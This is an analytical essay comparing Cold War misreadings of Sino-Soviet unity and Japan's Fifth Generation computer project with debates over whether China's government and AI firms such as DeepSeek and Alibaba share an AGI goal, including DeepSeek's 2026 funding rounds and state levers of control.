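In their August 1961 estimate, the agencies explained that communist unity had come from Moscow's overwhelming authority, which was now declining, and not from an absence of conflicting interests, as communist doctrine held. They predicted that smaller parties would bargain with both the Soviet Union and China. They also warned that disunity might sometimes make communist policy more aggressive, if leaders used hostility to the West to hold the movement together. But they still expected the alliance to keep enough unity to act together against the West,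 "especially in times of major challenge". Such a challenge came in October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. China publicly accused Khrushchev first of recklessness and then of surrender.

The CIA research paper *The State of Sino-Soviet Relations at the New Year* predicted in January 1963 that an open break would come "sooner or later". In July the agency circulated *Implications of the Sino-Soviet Rupture for the US*.

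### Who resisted, and why

Some of the resistance came from inside the CIA. At a meeting in 1960, senior experts on communist theory told the heretics that they had "19th-century minds" because they explained the quarrel by national interests. One of the heretics replied that this was better than having a 13th-century mind. The experts said that, in communist doctrine, disputes between socialist states were "non-antagonistic contradictions", which do not lead to a break. They knew the doctrine very well, but they were predicting the communists' behaviour from the communists' own account of it. Senior officers also took the sharp conclusions out of drafts, a senior person in a competing office tried to have the Sino-Soviet Studies Group closed, and one analyst who would not recant received a poor performance report.

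Policymakers were harder to persuade. In 1958 Walter Robertson, the assistant secretary of state for the Far East, wrote that China's leaders "slavishly" followed the line from Moscow. In June 1960, shortly before the Bucharest meeting broke down, Chiang Kai-shek, president of the Nationalist government on Taiwan, told President Eisenhower that the communist countries worked as a bloc and that none could act independently. Eisenhower replied that he found nothing to disagree with. Chiang had an interest in saying this, because American support for Taiwan depended partly on the belief that Beijing was Moscow's agent.

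In December 1959, Vice President Richard Nixon asked whether Khrushchev might be trying to create the appearance of a quarrel. Richard Bissell of the CIA replied that the agencies unanimously considered the strains genuine. Nixon and Defense Secretary Thomas Gates asked again in 1960. For some years after 1963, a few CIA officers still believed the dispute was a fraud. Most of them worked for James Angleton, the head of counterintelligence, who had accepted the theory from a Soviet defector, Anatoly Golitsyn. By then, the theory would have required the two governments to have staged the withdrawal of the experts and years of secret letters meant only for other communists.

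Two of the doubters were among the government's most experienced Soviet specialists. When President Kennedy asked three former or serving ambassadors to Moscow to comment on the February 1962 estimate, George Kennan argued that sharp military rivalry with the West would leave the two communist powers little choice but to suppress their differences. Llewellyn Thompson thought the agencies had exaggerated the likelihood of a break. Kennan's argument was good and would probably have persuaded most students of alliances. A year later Kennan, then ambassador to Yugoslavia, reported that Tito, who had been through a break with Moscow himself, could not understand why the Americans made so little of the rift.

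The belief in a single bloc affected how officials interpreted events. In HuffPost's *Two Shades of Red*, a former diplomat recalls a Khrushchev speech that some colleagues thought was as much about competition with China as about the United States. Both communist powers wanted to lead revolutionary movements in Africa and elsewhere. Kennedy took the speech as a challenge to America, and his administration then created counter-insurgency training programmes.

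In January 1962, State Department planners began to discuss what a permanent split between Moscow and Beijing might offer the United States. Little came of it, because Vietnam soon took up President Johnson's attention and seemed to show the bloc working together again. Both governments were arming North Vietnam, though much of this was parallel conduct by rivals, each trying to win Hanoi's favour. They did coordinate somewhat, since Soviet weapons crossed China by rail, but they quarrelled over the arrangements.

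In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the Ussuri River. That August the agencies wrote in *The USSR and China* (1969) that for the first time it was reasonable to ask whether a major war between the two could break out soon. Nixon, now president, visited Beijing in February 1972, more than eleven years after Western intelligence services had obtained the letters. Misjudgement explains only part of that delay. Republicans had blamed the Democrats for "losing" China to communism, so approaching Beijing would have done a Democratic president serious political harm. China was also intensely hostile to the United States for most of the 1960s.

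### Pressure as a way to divide the alliance

Some officials saw early that China and the Soviet Union might split, but disagreed about how to encourage it. Acheson favoured leaving China room to move away from Moscow. The historian interviewed in Asia Society's *How the Events of 1949 Shaped U.S.-China Relations Forever* says this was probably the best of bad options and that Acheson did not expect quick results. Yoshida Shigeru, Japan's prime minister for most of 1946 to 1954, held a similar view and wanted China to have more contact and trade with the non-communist world.

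John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, preferred pressure. In public he spoke as if communism were a monolith. According to a review in Opinion Archives, *The Long Peace, by John Lewis Gaddis*, the historian argued from declassified papers that Dulles privately thought skilful diplomacy could split China and the Soviet Union. On this view, American support for Taiwan in the crises of 1954–55 and 1958 was partly an attempt to divide them by putting pressure on China. *In the Shadow of the Monolith* (2016), a study of Yoshida's China policy, calls this approach a "hard wedge" because it aimed to make China depend more on the Soviet Union.

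The reasoning was that if the United States cut off China's trade and threatened it militarily, China would have to ask Moscow for more machinery, weapons and protection. Moscow could not afford to give everything China asked for, and would not risk a nuclear war over Taiwan. China's requests would irritate Moscow, whose refusals would anger Beijing. Trade with the West would instead relieve the Soviet Union of the burden and let the alliance continue cheaply.

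The intelligence agencies had looked at both methods in 1952 and doubted that either would work within two years. They thought Western concessions would not weaken the alliance, and that Western pressure would weaken China without dividing it from Moscow. The State Department's intelligence chief declined to endorse that passage of their assessment, saying that nobody had studied the question thoroughly enough.

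Later events fit Dulles's theory in some respects. China shelled the islands of Quemoy and Matsu in 1958 without telling Moscow in advance, and the Soviet Union refused to give China an atomic bomb. Ford argued in the early 1960s that nuclear weapons were central to the quarrel. American pressure had given China a strong reason to want them. But much of the dispute had little to do with pressure. The two parties fought over Stalin's reputation, the communes and the leadership of world communism. They also fought over Khrushchev's attempts to improve relations with Washington, which suggests that American friendliness towards the Soviet Union may have divided them as effectively as American threats against China. The theory remains plausible but unproven, because we can't know what would have happened under Acheson's policy.

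The theory also makes it hard to infer officials' beliefs from the policies they chose. Robertson, who thought Beijing was Moscow's obedient follower, and Dulles, who hoped to separate the two, could both support the same trade embargo. The embargo would have looked the same to a Chinese observer whichever view was behind it.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) invited foreign computer scientists to Tokyo and presented plans for a "fifth generation" of computers. Engineers had defined earlier generations by their components, from vacuum tubes to dense microchips, but MITI defined this one by its intended ability to reason from stored knowledge. Programmers would write facts and rules in a logical language, and the machine would answer a question by chaining them together. For example, given the rules that a certain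 infection causes fever and that a certain drug treats that infection, the computer could work out what to prescribe. Many processors would follow different chains at the same time to make this fast enough to be useful. The planners aimed for between 100 million and a billion inferences a second, when good machines managed fewer than 100,000. They hoped the technology would lead to computers that could translate, understand speech and give expert advice.

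MITI opened a research institute for the project, known as ICOT, in April 1982. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, came from one of the ministry's laboratories. Eight companies lent it researchers: Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Toshiba, Mitsubishi Electric, Oki, Matsushita and Sharp. It began with about 40 of them, most under 35 because Fuchi thought older engineers would be too set in their ways. The government spent about 54 billion yen on the project over ten years, or roughly $400 million.

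The best-known foreign interpretation was *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck. They presented the project, which their subtitle called "Japan's Computer Challenge to the World", as a national strategy to dominate the industry that would matter most in the coming decades, and urged the United States to respond with a national effort. Feigenbaum knew the field well, having helped to invent expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to new cases. He had also co-founded companies that sold them, so he stood to gain if Americans took the challenge seriously.

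Recent history made this interpretation plausible and gave observers good reason to take MITI's new announcement seriously. Between 1976 and 1980, MITI had sponsored a joint project on advanced microchips with five of Japan's largest electronics companies, and by 1982 Japanese companies were selling most of the world's newest memory chips.

### What other governments did in response

The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade. It paid for research on chips, parallel computers and AI, and for three military demonstrations: a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage a naval battle. *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, shows that Japan had little influence on the ambitions of DARPA's Robert Kahn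 for such a programme. The Japanese project made it much easier to win support for the programme in Congress.

American companies organised too. In 1982 William Norris, the head of Control Data, called competitors together to found a joint research company, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Its first chief executive was Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral who had been deputy director of the CIA. Competitors that pool their research risk an antitrust suit, so Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984. The act required courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against its harm to competition before ruling it illegal. It also made ventures that registered with the government liable only for the actual loss, instead of triple damages.

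Britain sent a delegation to the Tokyo conference, and an official committee under John Alvey of British Telecom then recommended a national programme. The Alvey programme began in 1983 with about £350 million over five years, of which the government paid £200 million and industry the rest. The European Community adopted ESPRIT, its programme for information technology, in 1984. The first phase cost about 1.5 billion European currency units, and companies paid half. European officials had been discussing such a programme with large electronics companies since before the Tokyo conference, mainly because American and Japanese companies were already beating European ones. As in Washington, Japan's announcement made existing plans more urgent.

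### What the Japanese companies were doing

In *Divided Sun* (1995), a study of MITI's computer projects based on interviews with officials and company managers, Scott Callon found persistent conflict between the ministry and the companies, among the companies, and between MITI and other ministries. The companies had needed MITI's help in the 1970s to catch up with IBM. By the early 1980s they were rich and technically strong, and many of their managers saw little commercial use in computers built for logical inference. MITI hoped they would share the cost of the Fifth Generation project, but they declined, and the government paid for it alone. They did lend researchers, partly to stay on good terms with the ministry.

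Callon also revised the story of the microchip project that had made MITI's reputation. The companies had done most of that research in their own laboratories and kept it secret from one another.

Fujitsu's and Hitachi's main business was selling large computers that ran IBM's software, so they had to follow IBM's designs closely. In June 1982, two months after ICOT opened, the FBI arrested employees of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric in a sting operation over stolen IBM secrets. Hitachi later pleaded guilty. It had been paying for details of IBM's next machine, so it evidently did not expect a Japanese design to replace that machine soon.

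ICOT built working machines, the largest with 512 processors, and some of its work on parallel programming was admired abroad. But five companies each built a different version of the parallel computer, so the project produced no common design. General-purpose microprocessors were improving so quickly that ordinary workstations overtook specialised inference machines. The hoped-for abilities in speech and translation did not arrive. When the project ended in June 1992, MITI offered its software free to anyone, including foreigners. The *New York Times* reported that the project had failed to produce technology that Japan's own computer industry wanted.

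### How the two mistakes differ

The Americans who believed in a communist bloc were right in 1951 and wrong by the early 1960s. They had good evidence of unity at first but kept their conclusion after the evidence changed. Those who feared Japan's Fifth Generation project were wrong from the beginning. They had good evidence of what a ministry, MITI, planned, and wrongly inferred from it how the industry would behave. More frequent reviews would have helped with the first mistake but not much with the second, since MITI's published plan stayed ambitious for years.

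In both cases it would have helped to ask what each partner was contributing. The Japanese companies' refusal to contribute was visible in the project's budget well before 1992. The government paid for everything because the companies would not, but many foreigners took the state funding as a sign of a strong partnership. The Soviet Union's withdrawal of its experts was just as informative, and the intelligence agencies changed their estimate within five months.

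The mistakes also had different consequences. By treating China as a Soviet instrument, American leaders gave up chances to deal with it separately and strengthened the case for fighting in Vietnam. Overestimating the Fifth Generation project mostly led governments to spend more on computer research, some of which proved useful. Japan's companies were formidable competitors in memory chips whether or not they followed MITI, so other governments had a sound reason to support their own industries, but less reason to copy the Japanese model. MCC, Alvey and ESPRIT all tried to get competing companies to do research together, partly on the argument that Japan's companies already did.

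## Whether China's government and developers share one goal for AI

American officials and executives have often claimed that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Some have cited this race when asking for more power plants, fewer state regulations or a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. As with Japan's Fifth Generation project, the Chinese government's plans are easy to obtain, but it is harder to find out whether the companies share its goals.

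### What the national plans ask for

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan in July 2017 with mostly economic targets. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) lists targets for the core AI industry of more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion (about $150 billion) by 2030, when China should be the world's primary centre of AI innovation. The planners also wanted AI to strengthen national defence and public administration, and they told officials to respect companies' choices of technical approach.

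The case that the planners also wanted AGI depends partly on the translation of one phrase in a list of research topics. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) translates it as mathematical models of "general artificial intelligence", while DigiChina's translators wrote "common AI data models". Either way, it is one of dozens of topics. Elsewhere in the list, the planners hoped for combined human and machine systems whose learning would approach or exceed human intelligence. That is closer to AGI, but it is still a research topic.

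In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Communist Party's leadership body, the Politburo, told officials to attach importance to developing "general artificial intelligence" and to preventing its risks. Jiang and Feng reported in *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances* that no Politburo statement had mentioned artificial general intelligence before. But the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is ambiguous. Heide notes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that translators also render it as "general-purpose AI", which could just mean a tool with many uses.

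Specialists disagree about how much this matters. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, argues in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that the Chinese term describes what the tool is for, whereas American definitions stress human-like intelligence. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably. They are probably right about researchers, who often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese words, but the Politburo may have used the term differently.

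China's leader, Xi Jinping, spoke to the Politburo about AI at greater length in April 2025. According to the state media account in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi wanted breakthroughs in basic theory but also told officials to be "strongly oriented toward applications" and to let companies lead innovation. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan followed in August. It set targets for how widely people use AI, but none for how capable the models should become. The main targets, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), are for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to have an "intelligent economy" by 2035.

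The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government released in March 2026 to set priorities through 2030, mentions AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the plan as the first consequential national policy document to do so. In Euclera's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*, the planners encourage work on AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". They also want a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", which they list under brain science. The government's annual work report for 2026 did not mention AGI. AI as a whole has become a much higher priority for the planners. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of it in the new plan, up from six in the 2021 plan.

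### What Liang Wenfeng and Eddie Wu want

Liang Wenfeng, who founded the developer DeepSeek with money from a hedge fund, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2023 that DeepSeek intended to build AGI. In 2024, Liang told 36Kr that the company would put research ahead of consumer products for the time being.

Eddie Wu, chief executive of the e-commerce and cloud computing company Alibaba, went further in a September 2025 speech in Hangzhou. He said that AGI "now appears to be a certainty" and would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people. ChinaTalk (2025) called this the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence.

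Wu's speech also promoted Alibaba's cloud business. TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025) reports that Wu expected only five or six cloud platforms to dominate the world market, and planned for Alibaba's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. Anyone who believes this forecast has a reason to rent computers from Alibaba. Liang and Wu may both sincerely want AGI, but Liang has described it as a research problem and Wu as a market.

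### The case for a single state programme

Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published the fullest argument for a shared goal a week after Wu's speech. Johnson argues that frontier research and the spread of AI through the economy are "two inseparable pillars" of one state programme. Adoption produces growth, which gives the party legitimacy and makes AI commercially worthwhile. Frontier research gives China general models that no foreign government can take away. On this view, an official who gets factories to use AI also helps China towards AGI.

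Johnson traces the programme through official acts. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to explore the uncharted parts of AI. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which aims to build agents with people's core mental abilities. Beijing published measures to promote general AI in 2023, the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened an AGI software centre in 2024, and Shanghai began its own AGI programme in April 2025. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its units to plan general models and industry-specific models together. Johnson interprets Alibaba's strategy and a private investment firm's decision to start an AGI company as businesses following the state's lead.

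The Beijing institute is the strongest evidence on this list because its stated purpose was AGI and officials funded it three years before the Politburo mentioned the subject. *Wuhan’s AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) also finds that China's top state-funded institutes are pursuing AGI. However, some of these institutes are pursuing it through embodied AI, which learns by acting in its surroundings, while DeepSeek and Alibaba have concentrated on large language models. State researchers and companies could share a goal but disagree about how to reach it, which would make a joint programme harder to run.

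*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a US congressional commission, makes a good case that adoption and research help each other. It describes how free Chinese models attract users, whose work leads to better models and then to more users. By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. But this doesn't show that Alibaba and the government share a goal, because the process would work just as well if Alibaba cared only about selling cloud services.

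### The case for several races

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke had argued the opposite in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, ten days before Wu's speech. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, that top leaders had not made it a national target, and that nobody had seen signs of Manhattan Project-style investment. In their account, the leadership wanted AI to help the economy move away from cheap exports, and the race to AGI was between American companies, which used the fear of Chinese AGI to resist regulation. They wrote mainly about leaders and advisers, so their argument is weaker on what the founders of Chinese companies wanted.

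China's political elite has also been divided over AGI. According to AEI's *China's AI Strategy*, some delegates to the national legislature enthusiastically supported an AGI "moonshot" in 2023, but a year later most thought AGI had little to do with China's economic problems.

RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes Beijing's aims as economic and military. The government's goal for 2030 is a $100 billion AI industry that adds more than $1 trillion of value elsewhere in the economy. RAND also points to a conflict for Chinese developers, who are short of advanced chips and so must choose between improving their next model and doing the slower work that would protect them from future sanctions. A government worried about dependence on foreigners could easily choose differently from a founder worried about competitors.

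The Carnegie Endowment found in a July 2025 history of Chinese AI policy that the government's priorities have changed repeatedly. Officials favoured growth from 2017 to early 2020. They then tightened control, fining Alibaba $2.8 billion, and loosened it after ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind. Different agencies gained influence as priorities changed. In April 2023, the same month that the Politburo endorsed general AI, the internet regulator proposed requiring developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data, which was effectively impossible. Scholars objected publicly and companies, especially Baidu, lobbied quietly. The regulator issued much softer rules in July, with the state's economic planning agency as the second signatory. If the Politburo had already settled on a plan to build AGI, the regulator was either unaware of it or had other priorities.

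Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) focuses on the companies, which it describes as competing to make models efficient, win users around the world and put AI into cars, phones and robots. It reports a general lack of interest in AGI as a turning point in history, and names Liang and Wu as exceptions. It attributes the companies' choices partly to government policy and partly to their shortage of chips and money.

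Johnson and Brookings agree on more than their titles suggest. Johnson accepts that the government cares a lot about adoption, and Brookings accepts that Chinese companies are rushing to build world-class models. Both also interpret ambiguous evidence in their own favour. Johnson treats adoption as part of the pursuit of AGI, so even strong official enthusiasm for factory robots could not count against the theory. Brookings treats efficiency as a separate race, although a developer that trains models more efficiently can also get closer to AGI on the same chips.

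### Where the money goes

China's public spending on AI does not look like a crash programme. ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?* presents a debate between an imagined believer and an imagined sceptic, in which the sceptic points out that an earlier national AI "megaproject" had only about $300 million, which officials divided among dozens of small research projects. RAND reports an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups. Alibaba alone plans to spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on AI infrastructure over three years, or roughly $17 billion a year. By comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, an average of about $160 billion each.

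These figures understate what the Chinese state contributes, because much of its help comes as cheap electricity, loans and preferential purchasing. They also don't show how much China would spend if its companies could buy all the chips they wanted. A government that badly wanted AGI might still have a small AGI budget if it could not get the hardware.

The conditions attached to the money are more informative about the government's goals than the totals. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management writes in the DigiChina forum that some data centres using Chinese-made AI chips have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half, and that the finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing. Both measures reward companies for using Chinese hardware, and do so equally whether a company is training a frontier model or running a customer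 service chatbot. The money is therefore good evidence that the government wants technological self-reliance, but much weaker evidence that it wants AGI.

### What companies have registered

Chinese regulators have required developers to file public-facing generative AI models before launch since 2023. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, analysed more than 6,000 filings made up to November 2025 and concluded that private companies dominated both model development and deployment. State-owned companies played a smaller part, with three models from China Mobile, five from China Telecom and seven from the computer maker Inspur. Public universities and agencies mostly built specialised tools, such as Tongji University's CivilGPT for civil engineers. Qian also found that most frontier developers built products for particular markets, while a minority that included DeepSeek and Moonshot concentrated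 on large general-purpose text models.

Qian takes this as evidence against a centrally guided race, but private companies also do most of the work in Johnson's theory, so their dominance is weak evidence by itself. The registry was designed to monitor products that might affect public opinion, so it omits military projects, internal company tools and research that has not become a product, where most of an AGI programme would be. It also records families of models instead of versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which changed foreign opinion of Chinese AI, share a single entry.

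The registry is better evidence on whether the companies divide up the work. The four largest technology companies have all registered tools for making virtual humans, which can host online shopping broadcasts, and all four have products for office work. A planner with scarce chips would have little reason to want four companies making the same products. The filings are therefore evidence against central direction of commercial products, but they don't show whether anyone directs the companies' most advanced research.

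### Why local governments pay for AI

Five provinces and cities (Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang) account for more than 80% of the models in Qian's data. They have many skilled engineers, and their local governments can afford to reward companies for filing models. Xuhui District in Shanghai raised its reward from 2 million yuan in 2023 to 5 million (about $715,000) in 2025. The developer MiniMax reported spending less than that, about $535,000, on rented computing to train its M1 model. A company might choose its address, or decide to file a model at all, because of a reward that large.

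Local officials want investment and a reputation for competence, and many cite the number of local models as proof of success. The north-eastern province of Liaoning responded to AI Plus with a target of a 100 billion yuan AI industry by 2027. Even Johnson's examples of local AGI programmes include competition for investment. In 2023 Anhui province co-hosted a national contest for applications of general AI, which attracted more than 300 teams, and offered large subsidies to winners who set up there. This is a sensible way to attract businesses, but it is little evidence of whether Anhui's officials expected anyone to build human-level AI.

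Central planners have tried to restrain some of this. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build data centres to meet targets, often without checking whether the area had enough electricity or customers. The new Five-Year Plan is meant to give the central government more say over where data centres are built. Planners would have had less to correct if local governments had been following a detailed national design.

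Local governments were still responding to Beijing. Carnegie called AI Plus a "policy meme", a slogan that makes it easier for people throughout the system to find money for related projects, though it wrote this a month before the State Council issued detailed guidance. By the standard of *Interstate Circuit*, a province that changes its budget to fit the slogan has gone beyond parallel conduct. So there is a reasonable case that central and local governments coordinate on AI adoption, but much less evidence that they coordinate on AGI.

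### Whether developers' aims moved in 2026

Developers' stated aims seem to have changed little in the first months of 2026, and Brookings still considered Liang and Wu unusual. The companies' circumstances changed more. Zhipu and MiniMax had gone public in Hong Kong, and Moonshot was expected to follow. Public shareholders will want revenue. Qian expected developers, particularly the big companies, to put more effort into useful applications while still competing on their best models.

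Some companies' conduct also moved closer to official priorities. According to Sun, Zhipu had adapted its models to Chinese chips before the government finished the Five-Year Plan, because public-sector customers in practice required it. Sun thinks the state shapes the incentives without telling companies which models to build. A company that shared the government's desire for self-reliance would be expected to make the same decision as one that only wanted the contracts. The government had now put general AI in a national plan, but only as something to explore.

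### Better evidence than stated goals

Almost every Chinese company would praise AI Plus, even if it disagreed with the policy, because officials control contracts and permits. Founders who talk about AGI may be trying to recruit researchers or impress investors. National plans are long and many agencies contribute to them, so a reader looking for a particular goal will often find a sentence that supports it.

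The absence of a goal from a plan is also weak evidence. A government that wanted AGI might keep quiet about it to avoid tighter export controls. A government that thought AGI was decades away might still pay today for chips, power stations and scientific training that would help a company trying to build AGI much sooner.

Budgets would be more useful evidence where they show officials choosing between frontier research and adoption. In the Five-Year Plan, the government promises only feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. If it built one and reserved it for a single developer's training run while hospitals and factories waited for computing time, that would be strong evidence that it put frontier AI first. For a company, the equivalent evidence would be the share of chips it uses to train new models rather than serve customers, and whether it protects long-term research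 when revenue falls.

Personnel records could show who is in charge. The Manhattan Project had a director, General Leslie Groves, with authority over its laboratories and contractors. An assessor who believes that China has a comparable programme should look for an official who can move researchers or chips between companies, and for engineers whom that official has moved. The criteria for promoting local officials would also help. If mayors are promoted for increasing the number of registered models and the use of AI in factories, most of them will work on those, regardless of any goal for AGI in the national plan.

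## DeepSeek and the state's means of control

A government may be able to make a developer obey even if their goals differ. China's party-state (the Communist Party and the government together) can do this through laws, permits, shareholdings and travel restrictions. DeepSeek is a good case for studying each of these. It had no outside shareholders until June 2026, but by that autumn state-owned investors were supplying about a quarter of its new funding.

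### How DeepSeek came to need outside money

Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, Zhejiang High-Flyer Asset Management, backed DeepSeek's founding in 2023, and Fortune (2026) names the fund as the company's owner. The fund kept paying for the research and Liang turned other investors away, so no official could influence the company by buying a stake.

The government took more interest after January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model became famous abroad. The Decoder reported that officials in Zhejiang province had begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers. It also reported that staff working on AI models had to hand in their passports, though outsiders could not tell whether the company or the government had ordered this. The company could have done so on its own, since hedge funds also guard their secrets closely.

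In spring 2026 DeepSeek changed its mind about investors and decided to sell shares, for ordinary commercial reasons. Reuters reported that the company wanted money for computing capacity and better employee benefits, in an article ARY News carried as *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion* (2026). ByteDance, Xiaomi and Tencent had each hired away a DeepSeek researcher. DeepSeek's revenue was also low, at about 475 million yuan ($71 million) in the first seven months of 2026, according to The Information (2026).

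### The June round

Liang first secured his own position. *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (ciw.news, 2026) describes an April company filing showing that his direct stake had risen from 1% to 34%. A partnership he controls held the other 66%.

In June DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including about 20 billion from Liang. The largest outside investors were the internet company Tencent, with 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL, with 5 billion, but neither received a vote. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* explains that investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, and could not sell for five years. They share the partnership's profits and losses, while Liang decides how it votes its stake in DeepSeek. In exchange, the private investors got access to financial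 information and preference in later rounds, according to EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round*.

The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which the government set up in early 2025, got better terms than the other outside investors. It bought shares directly in DeepSeek, received voting rights and may sell whenever it likes. But it invested only about 1 billion yuan ($150 million). The fund had at one point planned to lead the round, according to *Wall Street Journal* sources cited in Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. The sources did not say who reduced the amount. Liang may have wanted less state money, or the fund may have disliked the valuation, which had risen from a reported $10 billion in April to more than $50 billion.

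ciw.news concludes from the fund's vote that the state now has direct influence over DeepSeek's research plans, licensing and foreign deals. The size of the stake does not support this. A Chinese luggage maker disclosed in July that a fund it had invested in had paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek, which values the whole company at about 351 billion. At that price, 1 billion yuan buys slightly less than 0.3%. A shareholder with 0.3% of the votes can ask questions at a meeting but cannot outvote a founder who controls nearly all the rest. ciw.news does write of Beijing's "seat", but the reporting it cites describes voting rights and no place on the board.

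### The autumn round

DeepSeek began raising money again within weeks. It doubled its 50 billion yuan target, partly because the Nvidia servers it wanted were getting more expensive. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions had joined the round. A Chinese summary of the article's figures, 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), puts the state-owned share of the money at 27%, up from 2% in June.

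| | June 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | about 50 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value of DeepSeek afterwards | about 350 billion yuan | about 615 billion yuan |
| Tencent | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| CATL and its chairman | 5 billion | 10 billion |
| National AI fund | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| All state-owned investors | 2% of the money | 27% of the money |

State investors own roughly a twentieth of DeepSeek. The new investors bought in through a second partnership, which holds 17.3% of the company, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). If they all paid the same price, the state-owned investors' 27% gives them an indirect claim on about 4.7% of DeepSeek. The AI fund's June purchase adds about 0.2%.

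They also have no votes through the new partnership, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026), a report on Hangzhou's city news site. It describes a change in the company register, where the share of the partnership held by one of Liang's companies fell from 83.33% to 0.0001% when 31 investors joined. This does not necessarily mean Liang gave up control, because a partnership's manager often keeps only a token holding, and he still owns 99% of the company that has it.

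The register also shows that DeepSeek's registered capital has risen from 15 million yuan in April, when Liang and his partnership held all of it, to 19.9 million now. Unless they have sold shares, they still hold at least 75%. Other people have some of the economic interest in that stake, since ciw.news puts Liang's combined share in April at 84%, but Liang controls the votes.

The rise in state money could still matter if Beijing arranged it. China Mobile and a company under Citic Securities each supplied about 7.7% of the round, and China Telecom, the insurer China Life and the investment bank CICC also took part. The party appoints the heads of the largest state-owned companies, so it could have told them to invest. The companies also had their own reasons to invest. The telecoms companies rent out computing power and could sell more of it with DeepSeek's models, while Citic Securities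 is preparing DeepSeek's planned listing on the Shanghai stock exchange. Tencent and CATL put in more than any state-owned investor and got no votes either, which suggests the shares were attractive without an order from Beijing.

### Powers that need no shares

Most of the party-state's power over DeepSeek does not depend on shareholding. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to help with intelligence work. There is no well-documented public case of its use on an AI developer, but this is weak evidence that it has not been used, because the law also requires those who help to keep the work secret. Chinese security agencies also obtained companies' help for many years before the law existed. In 2004 Yahoo's Chinese operation gave the authorities account details that helped to convict the journalist Shi Tao, who was sentenced to ten years in prison.

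By contrast, the government routinely uses registration and content rules, and a public chatbot cannot launch without a security assessment. The rules require AI systems to reflect "socialist core values" and refuse to produce content that subverts state power, according to *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. These rules give officials close control over what a chatbot tells the Chinese public, but less influence over which research a company pursues.

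In October 2026 the government proposed draft rules that would extend its control to exports of 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. Days later, a social media account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps, but Beijing wanted more oversight when a company transfers the model itself. Open-weight developers such as DeepSeek transfer the model with every release.

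Party committees are common in Chinese companies, but their influence is hard to assess. The party's constitution calls for a party organisation wherever at least three members work, and official figures showed that 73% of private companies had one by the end of 2017. In a state-owned company, the committee discusses major decisions before the board does. A private company's committee has no such formal right and may do little more than hold study sessions, but its members can report on the company to the party. It is hard to find cases in which a committee overruled the founder of an AI developer, though a quiet intervention would leave little evidence.

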